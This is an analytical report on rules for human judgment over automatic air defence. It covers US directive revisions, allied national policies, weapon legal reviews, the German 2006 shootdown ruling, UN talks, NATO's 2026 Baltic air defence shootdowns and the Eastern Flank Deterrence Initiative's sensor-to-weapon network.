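Networked defence is the change that matters most for coalitions. Read literally, the 2012 wording exempted a warship that automatically defended itself but not one that automatically defended a neighbouring ship. The 2023 text exempts both, as well as a battery that protects a base many kilometres away. It does not specify whose base or whose radar, so an American battery defending an allied airbase with an ally's track data seems to fit the wording. A city is a harder case because it is not obviously an "installation with personnel".

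The clause on uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one that protects people. It does not require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or part of a saturation raid. It could apparently cover a supervised weapon that automatically defends an uncrewed boat against a single slow drone, even when the operator has minutes to approve the shot.

When the 2023 text came out, a Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". That seems fair for the definitions. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group. The 2023 text uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. The clause on uncrewed vehicles looks like more than a clarification. The new waiver clause probably makes less difference than it first appears, because a separate paragraph still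 requires a legal review of every such weapon.

Neither version distinguishes between crewed and uncrewed targets. The 2012 text barred weapons from selecting humans as targets, but a crewed aircraft is still equipment, and a supervised weapon could fire on one under either version.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

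The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems that are reliable, controllable and respect the chain of command, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each shot.

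No revised directive appears to be public, though the department could have issued one without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Until a new version is published, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to American policy.

Gallego warned that a hurried revision could endanger allies and partners as well as US forces. He asked what would offset the risk if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile moved to put the current standard into law. The committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate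 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would protect the phrase from a quick rewrite, but the bill would not spell out what that judgment looks like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Military doctrine may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode unless the official meant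 only newer AI software.

### The allies' positions

The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all resting on what it calls one legal substrate. The wording varies further among European governments. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The United States prefers "judgment" because a commander can exercise judgment over an attack without controlling the weapon at the moment it fires. Critics such as Bode and Watts set the stricter test described in the previous section.

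The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A human can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The policy is close to the American position. It has no special exemption for air defence because supervised fire already meets the standard.

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks, it defined these as weapons with no human supervision at all and excluded existing automatic systems. Its defence ethics committee took a similar position in 2021, accepting lethal weapons with some autonomous functions as long as human commanders keep control. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely outside human control and backed an international ban on them. In 2022, Germany,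 France, the Netherlands and several other states proposed at the UN talks to ban weapons of that kind and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

The Dutch government supports meaningful human control but accepts that humans can exercise it when planning an attack as well as in the seconds before firing. The definition it gave the UN talks in 2017 covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. The United States, which operates Patriot as the Netherlands does, would treat the system in automatic mode as an autonomous weapon that is exempt from senior review. Under the Dutch definition, it may not be an autonomous weapon, provided that an operator can really stop the attack. The Dutch classification is less certain at short range, where an interceptor may reach its target before anyone can react.

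Poland joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles at the UN talks. The articles would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war and require precautions for the rest, but would not require a human to approve each shot. Of the allies discussed here, only Belgium seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its parliament passed a resolution in 2018 calling for one and asking that Belgian forces never use such weapons. The resolution puts political pressure on the government but does not legally bind a battery's crew.

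| Country | Human role required | Targets covered | Are existing air defences exempt? | Law or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design must allow appropriate human judgment | All, but the air defence exemption covers only materiel | From senior review only, if supervised | Policy |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate involvement | No separate target list | No, but supervision can meet the standard | Policy |
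| France | Human command and control | Lethal weapons | Yes, existing automatic systems are outside the category it renounces | Policy |
| Germany | No weapon completely outside human control | Lethal weapons | Supervised systems are outside the proposed ban | Policy, plus constitutional limits |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control, including in planning | No separate target list | Outside its 2017 definition if an operator can stop the attack | Policy |
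| Poland | Precautions and compliance with the law of war | Depends on the law of war | No blanket exemption, but no approval of each shot | Proposal for international rules |
| Belgium | Resolution opposes fully autonomous weapons | No separate target list | Supervised systems appear to be outside its aim | Parliamentary resolution |

Most of these are policies that a government can change without passing a law. Some were written as internal procedures and others as negotiating positions. A commander can't infer from them what a particular allied battery may do at a given time, because that depends on the national caveats and ROE in force. The planners of the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative face the problem of combining those caveats and rules in one operation.

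### Why allies can review the same weapon and disagree

International law imposes one duty before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". All NATO members except the United States and Türkiye are parties. The United States still conducts legal reviews because its own policy requires them.

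The treaty does not set out a procedure or make states publish their findings. Each party has to reach its own conclusion, even about a weapon that an ally has already reviewed and sold to it. Several things can make the conclusions differ:

- The two states may have different obligations. European allies are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, and the United States is not. The difference matters most in peacetime air defence, where the law of armed conflict may not apply.
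- They may plan to use the weapon differently. Automatic fire at ballistic missiles over an empty desert raises fewer questions than automatic fire at slow, low tracks near a civilian airport.
- They may have different test data, or run different software versions.
- One may treat a software update as a new weapon that needs another review, while the other treats it as maintenance.

Suppose two allies buy the same battery. One expects to use it only in a war zone closed to civilian flights, so it approves automatic mode for all tracks the system classifies as hostile. The other will station it under busy air routes and approves automatic fire only at ballistic missiles. Both reviews could be correct, since the lawyers were assessing different uses. A commander who knew only that both countries had approved the weapon would not know that they had approved different uses of automatic fire.

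The Pentagon is now trying to make its reviews of counter-drone systems faster and easier to reuse. A memorandum dated 28 September 2026 tells officials to treat delays in approving these systems as an operational risk (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, and parts of the department will share completed reviews, according to the department's announcement (reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't need an extensive review (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*).

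The corrected version is dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews go to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, instead of through a deputy general counsel whose role the first version described.

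Sharing reviews makes sense when two services use the same jammer in the same way. It is riskier when the second user has changed the software or moved the weapon to busier airspace, since the earlier conclusion may no longer apply. The 10-day clock starts only once the lawyers have the necessary information, so much depends on whether they can insist on test results first. The memorandum mainly concerns protecting American airspace and does not change the rules for operational use. It provides for American organisations to share reviews with each other, and an ally that received one would still have to do its own under Article 36.

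### Who is aboard: the German ruling of 2006

German law sets a limit that no weapon setting can satisfy by itself. An aviation security law of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision on 15 February 2006.

The court gave two reasons. The constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons when helping civilian authorities in such an emergency. More fundamentally, the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects for the rescue of others, violating their right to life and human dignity, even if they had only minutes to live. The court saw no such violation if the aircraft had nobody aboard, or only the attackers.

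In 2012 the court's full bench relaxed the first restriction by allowing the armed forces to use military weapons in exceptional emergencies of catastrophic proportions. It kept the protection of innocent people aboard. The 2006 judgment concerned a crime or terrorist attack in peacetime, not defence against a military attack, so it does not stop a German battery from firing on enemy bombers in a war.

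The ruling matters most before a war, when an unidentified aircraft may be an airliner with a broken transponder, a hijacked plane or a hostile drone. Radar can measure an object's speed and size but not how many people are aboard. If a German crew cannot rule out that innocent people are aboard, it may not shoot the aircraft down, even if the aircraft is very likely to hit a city. American commanders do not face the same constitutional rule, but Poland has a similar one because its Constitutional Tribunal struck down a comparable provision in 2008.

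Shooting down drones avoids this problem, and German governments have relied on this distinction. In January 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to let the armed forces fire on drones when the police could not deal with them. The bill lapsed with the change of government, and the next cabinet revived the plan late that year. The proposal covers only aircraft without people aboard, so it leaves the 2006 protection intact. It also makes identification more important, because a crew must be sure that what looks like a large drone isn't a piloted light aircraft.

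### What the UN talks have produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

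The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. As of July 2026, Just Security judged that governments had not met the core goals, largely because they disagree about definitions. The forum discussing the treaty decides by consensus. According to a January 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing, about 30 countries had called for a pre-emptive ban. The US government did not support a ban, arguing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

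Since 2023 the expert group has had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement, which may or may not be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. By objecting, any member can block the conference from adopting new rules or renewing the mandate.

The 2025 versions of the group's working text describe these weapons as able to identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This description applies whether the weapon is attacking or defending, so it could cover Patriot in automatic mode. A government could answer that the system falls outside the description because an operator who can stop each shot is intervening, or at least able to. The Dutch definition tends to support that reading, while the American one counts the same system as autonomous.

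The draft would prohibit only weapons that nobody can use lawfully. It would set conditions on the others it covers, such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area the weapon operates. A short-range defence that fires only at incoming missiles could meet such conditions fairly easily. A long-range battery would have more trouble, especially if it engages many kinds of aircraft for weeks at a time in airspace that airliners also use.

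## The Baltic air defence mission of 2026: who may order a shot

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets of their own, so other NATO members have taken turns guarding their airspace since 2004. In 2026 NATO turned this mission from air policing into air defence and gave its military commanders more power to order a shot without asking governments first. Jets on the mission shot down at least four drones between May and September. Pilots fired every shot, and none was a human-supervised autonomous engagement. The mission shows how allies can pool engagement authority, but not that they agree on automatic fire.

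### Escorting aircraft and shooting at them

Under air policing, fighters take off to meet an aircraft, identify it and, if necessary, escort it. In the Baltics this mostly meant Russian military planes flying over international waters between Kaliningrad and the Gulf of Finland. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, described air policing as a peacetime mission that deters Russia by showing that the alliance has noticed (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*). Hinds (2026), the general who heads NATO's Allied Air Command, writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Act* that "Air Policing is about law enforcement; Air Defence is about warfighting." In practice, NATO now plans for drones and cruise missiles as well as crewed aircraft.

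Little is public about who had to approve a shot under the old mission, partly because it fired none until May 2026. After the change, European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reported that commanders would no longer need to consult the political level before shooting down a drone, implying that they previously did. But ERR News' *Going from air policing to defense yields clearer chain of command* reported that Jaak Tarien, a former head of the Estonian Air Force, assumed a minister had to approve each shot but didn't know. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO's command took the final decision on a shot in June, a month before the change. Perhaps governments had to consent, in advance or by telephone, while a NATO headquarters gave the order.

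Tarien thought the main gain was clarity. NATO had added so many missions along its eastern flank, nearly a dozen at one point by some counts, that it was not always obvious which one a jet was flying under or what its pilot was supposed to do.

### From the 2025 incursions to the Ankara summit

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 drones entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down at least three, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty and asked its allies for more air defences, including Patriots. Germany's deputy defence minister replied that Patriots were better placed in Ukraine (Kostina and Mazurenko, 2025, *Poland requests additional air defence systems from NATO after Russian drone attack*).

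NATO then launched Eastern Sentry, which sent more fighters, surveillance aircraft and air defence systems to the eastern flank. Later that month, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets flew alongside them, and nobody fired. In response, Estonia's government made the switch from air policing to air defence one of its goals.

Military commanders also wanted faster decisions. Hinds argued that governments should settle the rules of engagement and political approval beforehand, because modern warfare is too fast for "burdensome political approval cycles during an engagement". A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 3 km in each minute a commander spends seeking approval.

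SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, took proposals to the ambassadors of NATO's 32 members early in 2026. According to DroneXL's summary of a Politico report, he wanted to move air defence units between countries and set their alert levels without formal approval from each government. The proposals targeted national caveats, which had also frustrated NATO commanders in Afghanistan. Grynkewich told US senators in March that the alliance was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades.

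The power to move a battery or raise its alert level is different from engagement authority. A commander could be free to station an allied battery in Lithuania and still need its government's permission to fire.

Political pressure grew during the spring. In May, Latvian authorities chose not to shoot at drones that had entered the country. The incidents caused a political crisis that led to a change of government, according to Darik News' *НАТО свали дрон, навлязъл във въздушното пространство на Латвия* (2026). At the end of the month, a Russian drone hit an apartment block in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people.

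NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and the Baltic governments announced that the alliance had agreed to convert the mission from air policing to air defence. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) mentions integrated air and missile defence only as a capability in which members are investing, and NATO's list of key announcements (2026) omits the Baltic change. The public therefore has to rely largely on Baltic ministers, who did not disclose the full terms. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said he could not go into the details of the powers given to SACEUR and the pilots (ERR News, *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission*, 2026).

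Lithuania's defence ministry confirmed that NATO reclassified the fighters in August as part of its wider air defence mission (*NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, Daily Baltic, 2026). The ministry said this would let NATO send air defences more quickly to where they were most needed, which is close to what Grynkewich had asked for. Countries still rotate every four months.

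### What commanders gained and what governments kept

Pevkur gave the most detailed description of the new procedure in an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, *Liitlaste piloodid saavad suurema otsustusõiguse Eestis õhuohtudele reageerimisel*. SACEUR has delegated most of the authority to the air operations centre at Uedem in Germany. Controllers identify the object, for example by radar, and the pilot then identifies it by eye. Once it is confirmed that damage on the ground can be avoided or kept to a minimum, the pilot may fire without contacting a capital. Pevkur did not say who confirms this.

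The authority may extend to crewed aircraft. Estonia's defence ministry said that NATO could, if necessary, shoot down Russian fighters in Estonian airspace, according to Novinky's *NATO může nad Estonskem sestřelovat ruské stíhačky, řeklo Novinkám tamní ministerstvo obrany* (2026). The ministry's statement doesn't mean that pilots would have fired on the MiGs of September 2025. Tarien still defends the decision to shadow them, and Grynkewich has said that shooting down an uncrewed drone is a much easier decision than attacking a crewed aircraft, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

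The procedure applies only where the country that sent the jet has set no restrictions of its own. Pevkur said that rules on the use of force could differ between countries but that the restrictions were known well in advance. Neither he nor the other Baltic ministers listed them, so it is unclear, for example, which countries' pilots may fire at crewed aircraft.

A summit decision to change SACEUR's authority does not alter member states' constitutions, so some national restrictions remain. Under the 2006 German ruling described in the previous section, a German pilot on the mission could not lawfully shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people aboard, even if Uedem permitted it.

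The restrictions also change as the contributors rotate. In September, Italian Eurofighters were flying from Šiauliai in Lithuania, and Turkish F-16s and Spanish F-18s from Ämari in Estonia. The duty officer at Uedem might therefore have to consider three sets of national rules when choosing which jets to send. If the nearest pair is not allowed to fire at a particular target, sending another pair takes longer.

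Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, a trade summary, argues that NATO's military command, rather than a national capital, would now be responsible for a misidentification over Vilnius. The command would make the decision to fire, but it would not necessarily bear legal responsibility. The pilot and aircraft still belong to a national air force, and the Ankara announcements did not address who would answer for a mistake.

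They also did not address automatic fire, which matters more as ground-based missile batteries join the fighters. In November, allied jets practised defending the region against drones alongside Lithuanian NASAMS batteries, according to UNIAN. An order from Uedem permitting a battery to engage would not settle whether its crew had to approve each launch.

### The four shootdowns

The mission's jets fired both before and after the August change.

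| Date | Over | Jets | Who decided, according to public accounts | What the drone was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Estonia | Romanian F-16s | Unclear: Estonia's minister said "we decided" | Most probably a stray Ukrainian drone |
| 8 June | Latvia | French Rafales | NATO command | Suspected stray Ukrainian drone |
| 14 August | Unclear, but not Lithuania | Italian Eurofighters | Unclear | Stray Ukrainian drone |
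| 15 September | Lithuania | Italian Eurofighters | Unclear | Probably Russian |

Latvia warned Estonia about the drone, and Estonian radar then detected it (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). NATO's air operations centre at Uedem scrambled two Romanian F-16s from Lithuania. The Romanian defence ministry said the pilots completed the identification and engagement authorisation procedures before launching a missile, but it did not name the officer or government that authorised the shot (Marica, 2026, *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission*). Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said "we decided" to bring the drone down because of its trajectory (Associated Press report in LatestLY, 2026, *Romanian F-16 Fighter Jet Shoots Down What's Believed To Have Been a*). By "we" he could have meant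 Estonia or the allies together.

On 8 June, Latvia's army confirmed at 9:40 that a drone was entering the country from Russia, and at 10:05 that NATO jets had shot it down, according to Mondo's *NATO lovci otvorili vatru* (2026). A French pilot had identified the drone and fired over an uninhabited area. HuffPost Greece's *Κατάρριψη drone από γαλλικό μαχητικό Rafale στη Λετονία* (2026) reports that Latvia's defence minister, Raivis Melnis, said NATO's command had taken the final decision. This is the clearest public statement about who decided any of the four shots. It predates the Ankara summit, so allies had evidently let a NATO headquarters decide before they changed the mission.

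The 14 August engagement is the least documented. TGCOM24 (2026) reported that Italian Eurofighters took off from Šiauliai to shoot down a drone that proved to be a Ukrainian one off course, but it did not name the country where this happened or the person who gave the order. The country can't have been Lithuania, where the first shootdown came a month later. It is also unclear whether the pilots were flying under the old mandate or the new one, because Lithuania's ministry said only that the reclassification happened in August.

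The drone of 15 September entered Lithuania from Belarus and spent about half an hour in its airspace before Italian pilots shot it down near the village of Pratkūnai. Officials examined the wreckage, and one saw a high probability that the drone had carried explosives, according to ERR News' *Estonian minister* (2026). The mission is designed to react in less than half an hour, in which a drone flying at 50 metres per second could cover 90 km.

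Waiting for permission may not have been the cause. In Daily Baltic's *Herem calls for more detailed air threat alerts* (2026), Martin Herem, who had become Estonia's defence minister by November, said that NATO jets were already in the air over the Baltic states before drones arrived, but that firing was not always possible or wise. A low-flying drone may have houses or people behind it, and shots close to the Russian border could be unsafe. Sleet and the drone's small heat signature can also make it hard to hit, he said. Delegating authority removes the delay of asking a government, but it does not solve these problems.

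### When the drone comes from a friendly country

Ukraine attacks ports, refineries and other targets in north-western Russia with long-range drones, and Russian electronic warfare pushes some of them off course. Russia can do this by drowning out or falsifying the satellite signals that many drones use to navigate. European Pravda reported in July that most recent drone incursions on NATO's eastern flank had involved Ukrainian drones that had gone off course.

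Lithuania accuses Russia of diverting the drones to make the Baltic states look like accomplices in Ukrainian attacks. In May, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that the Baltic states were giving Ukraine an "air corridor" and threatened Latvia with retaliation, according to Radio Tavisupleba's *ნატოს პილოტებს უფლება მიეცათ, ჩამოაგდონ საჰაერო სივრცის დამრღვევი რუსული თვითმფრინავები*. Latvia denied the claim. Shooting down stray drones gives these governments some evidence that they are not letting Ukraine use their airspace, even when they are fairly sure the drones are Ukrainian.

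A hostile track is harder to define when a drone arriving from Russia may be Ukrainian, because air defenders normally treat an object's origin as a clue to its identity. After the June shootdown, the Latvian army said the drone had entered from Russia because of Russian electromagnetic warfare, but did not say who had launched it. The Jerusalem Post still called it Russian in its headline, *French fighter jet shoots down Russian drone in NATO airspace*.

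The Baltic mission seems to choose targets by the danger they pose, not by whether they belong to an enemy. Nausėda spoke of destroying "objects that pose a threat", and Pevkur justified the May shot by the drone's trajectory. If a unit on weapons tight could fire only at enemy objects, it would have to let a stray Ukrainian drone continue, even one carrying explosives toward a town. By Hinds's definition, shooting down a friendly country's lost drone is closer to law enforcement than to warfighting, and probably three of the four shots were of this kind.

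A criterion based on danger is easier to apply when a pilot can look at the object. A small civilian aircraft with a broken transponder may also be low, slow and off its route. A battery that fired automatically on those features alone could kill the people aboard. The Baltic shootdowns are therefore weak evidence that the same criterion would be safe for automatic fire.

Who owned the drone still matters afterwards. Kyiv apologised over a Ukrainian drone, while a Russian one could become part of a wider confrontation. Ownership may also affect who pays for damage on the ground.

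### Poland's request to fire over Ukraine

The Baltic arrangement covers allied airspace. In November 2026 Poland asked its allies to consider also shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine, after three objects crossed the Polish border on the 20th during a Russian attack on Ukraine. European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) describes the objects as three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine* reports two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Poland's defence minister confirmed that one was a Kh-101. Russia's ambassador rejected the Polish accusations.

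Three days later, at a meeting of NATO ambassadors, Poland raised the idea of shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine when they were heading toward NATO territory. Some countries supported the idea, but the discussion was preliminary and the allies made no decision, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine*. But Poland's defence ministry said NATO had rejected the idea, UNIAN reported. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministry took the lack of agreement as a refusal. NATO's spokesperson declined to describe the talks. The alliance sent a radar aircraft to monitor eastern Poland, and SACEUR considered sending more forces.

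Bloomberg's sources said that such a step would need every ally to agree and SACEUR to coordinate it. Ukraine might also have to send warnings and open its airspace to the alliance. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that a missile approaching Polish airspace was already a direct threat, so shooting it down at Ukraine's request would be self-defence, according to UNN's *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine*. The main objection is that NATO could become a party to the war. Governments that had let SACEUR's officers decide whether to shoot down a drone over Estonia were not ready to give them the same authority over missiles in Ukrainian airspace.

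Poland is also planning a no-fly zone along its eastern border. Its deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said on 25 November that pilots there would be able to shoot down incoming objects without the visual identification that Pevkur had included in NATO's procedure. Skipping that step could save critical time against a cruise missile, but it is riskier against a slow object, which might be a lost light aircraft. Pilots from other countries flying over Poland might also have to follow stricter rules from their own governments.

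## The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative: agreeing rules when permissions differ

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is a plan to link sensors, drones, missile batteries and artillery along NATO's borders with Russia and Belarus, so that a radar in one country can direct a weapon in another. NATO and the US Army want a first version working against drones in 2027. The allies have not publicly settled whether a sensor may trigger a weapon without a human order. In May 2026, an officer working on the plan called this one of its remaining hurdles.

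### What the plan contains

US Army Europe and Africa and NATO's Allied Land Command developed the initiative through war games. General Christopher Donahue, who then led the US command, first discussed it at a conference in Germany in July 2025. It was earlier called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, but MDAA, an American group that campaigns for missile defence, describes it as a collection of capabilities spread across 50 countries that supports NATO's existing defence plans.

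Only uncrewed systems would operate in a zone close to the border, with conventional brigades behind it. In AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026), General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, said that sensors on the ground, in the air and in space would detect enemy forces and activate drones, land robots, and automatic air and missile defences. MDAA says the zone could expand east before a crisis "as authorities change", which presumably means as governments grant wider permissions.

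The most important part for air defence is the "data backbone", the network that joins the allies' equipment. Participants in a June 2026 trial in Germany said the old way of sharing data needed a separate connection for every pair of systems, like a telephone switchboard. Captain Bennett Hellman, a US Army engineer, said the backbone works more like a radio channel that everyone tunes into. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that during the trial his team sent Lithuanian radar data to devices that Finnish platoon leaders would use. Six other countries had joined the United States on the network by the end of that month.

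German forces tested uncrewed ground vehicles and counter-drone equipment in Lithuania in September 2025, and a December demonstration in Finland focused on resilient networks and AI decision support, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Forging Strength through Unity* (2025). In March 2026 Estonia hosted Digital Shield 2.0, an exercise in passing air surveillance data into command systems, which the U.S. Army's *Army secretary highlights UAS marketplace, acquisition reform at Eurosatory 2026* describes as successful. In Romania, a team combined three radars from different manufacturers into one national air picture in four days without modifying them, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*.

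All these tests moved data or tried out equipment. No published account describes a sensor in one country triggering a weapon in another without a human order.

Adamowski (2026) reported in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* that the 2027 target is an initial counter-drone capability. myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* lists eight countries in the first phase: Finland, the three Baltic states, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. Engineers from twelve allied countries are learning to build national nodes, which connect each country's own systems to the network.

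### "Under human responsibility"

Lowin said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, human operators would have the final say on whether a drone may strike. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, told reporters that people would decide what a drone does but would not have to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". In December, Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, spoke of "enabling autonomous kill webs at scale", with a single control station running satellites, ground robots and strike drones. A kill web is a network in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. The quotation comes from *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing 'Kill Web' Across NATO's Eastern Flank* (DeCamp, 2026),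 published on a site that campaigns against American wars.

These statements can all be true because "responsibility" is a loose word. A commander who switches a battery to automatic mode is responsible for what it shoots down, and so is an operator who orders each launch. Lowin's promise is compatible with either arrangement. Giving a human the final say on each strike is much stricter, since it amounts to semi-automatic engagement. But TechRadar was describing strike drones, and incoming missiles leave far less time to decide.

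Brigadier General Chris Gent, a deputy chief of staff at Allied Land Command, said sensors along the eastern flank should be able to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". He was speaking to Defense News for a report from Latvia, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (Ruitenberg, 2026). An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a jammer or a missile. Gent said one hurdle was that NATO countries give different levels of permission for autonomous sensors to fire effectors. Peacetime drone incursions were forcing governments to debate this in real time, including where a drone might land if shot down.

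"Trigger" could mean several things here. A sensor can cue a weapon, which means showing it where to look. V Corps, the US Army headquarters that works with allies on the eastern flank, already describes AI-enabled sensors doing this (Blanco 2026, *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line*). The sensor's data can also serve as a recommendation in a semi-automatic engagement, or as a firing command in a supervised automatic one. Allies have little reason to disagree about cueing, because nobody has decided to shoot yet. They disagree about firing, so one possible solution is to send every battery the same message and let each battery's national rules determine whether it is a cue, a recommendation or a command.

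Norrie said in December that every nation would keep ownership and control of its data. In the published reports, he did not say who would control the link between that data and another nation's launcher.

### Why close allies still disagree

*Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains where such differences come from. Goddard, a Royal Navy barrister then teaching at the US Naval War College, starts from the rule that a state is nearly always responsible for what its own armed forces do, and that its own legal obligations determine whether their conduct was lawful. A joint operation can therefore be lawful for one participant and unlawful for another. Each government wants enough control over its forces to satisfy itself that they are acting lawfully, even when its allies are already satisfied.

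Allies can differ because they have signed different treaties, but Goddard thinks this is easy to overstate, since much of the law of war binds every state as custom. He considers differences in interpretation arguably more important. The United States, for example, counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets, while many of its allies read the same rule more narrowly.

Even allies who agree on what the law means may apply it differently to the facts. Several countries in the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan disagreed about whether they were in an armed conflict. Such disagreements matter for automatic air defence because a government may permit automatic fire in war but forbid it in peace.

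Finally, governments differ in how much legal risk they will accept. A European state that shoots down the wrong aircraft may face a binding judgment from the European Court of Human Rights. The United States answers to a UN committee on similar rights, but the committee's findings do not formally bind it. Two governments could therefore agree on every rule and still give their crews different instructions.

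Goddard calls managing these differences legal interoperability. In his account, coalition members can all adopt the most restrictive position among them, or each can act up to its own legal limits, but real coalitions settle somewhere in between. He argues that common rules become more valuable as forces become more integrated. A network in which one country's radar can trigger another's missile is very integrated, which strengthens the case for common rules. It also gives each government more reason to worry about what the others do with its data.

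### Ways to combine national limits

If the whole force followed the strictest state's rules, any battery could take over from any other, and crews would have one set of instructions to learn. But one cautious government could then remove automatic fire from the whole force, including against ballistic missiles, when a crew may have less than half a minute to decide. Goddard adds that states can interpret identical wording differently, and may still refuse to rely on an ally's decision.

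**Common rules with national caveats** are NATO's normal practice, and the coalition loses only the permissions each government withholds. Commanders often record the differences in a matrix that lists each country's position on each issue. Formal caveats may not cover every difference, though. Two countries may have the same rule against firing at unidentified aircraft but require different amounts of evidence to call an aircraft identified.

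Planners can assign sectors or targets according to each battery's permissions. They can give slow drones to a battery that needs an order for each shot, and put one with wider permission on the likely missile routes. No government has to change its rules. But there are rarely enough batteries to place them by legal permission as well as by range and terrain, and the arrangement is fragile. Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială*, which draws on documents obtained by the German newspaper Bild, reports that when one node in the network fails, others immediately take over its functions. If the replacement battery has narrower permissions, the sector will be defended under tighter rules just after losing a node.

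**Advance approval of target classes.** Governments could agree before a crisis that crews may fire automatically at, say, ballistic missiles and uncrewed aircraft. This gives ministers time to consider the decision and avoids the German constitutional bar on killing innocent people aboard an aircraft. The approach depends on classifying each track correctly. In 2003 a Patriot shot down a Tornado that matched the software's criteria for a missile. Being uncrewed is also a poor guide to whether an aircraft is dangerous or whose it is, as stray Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states showed.

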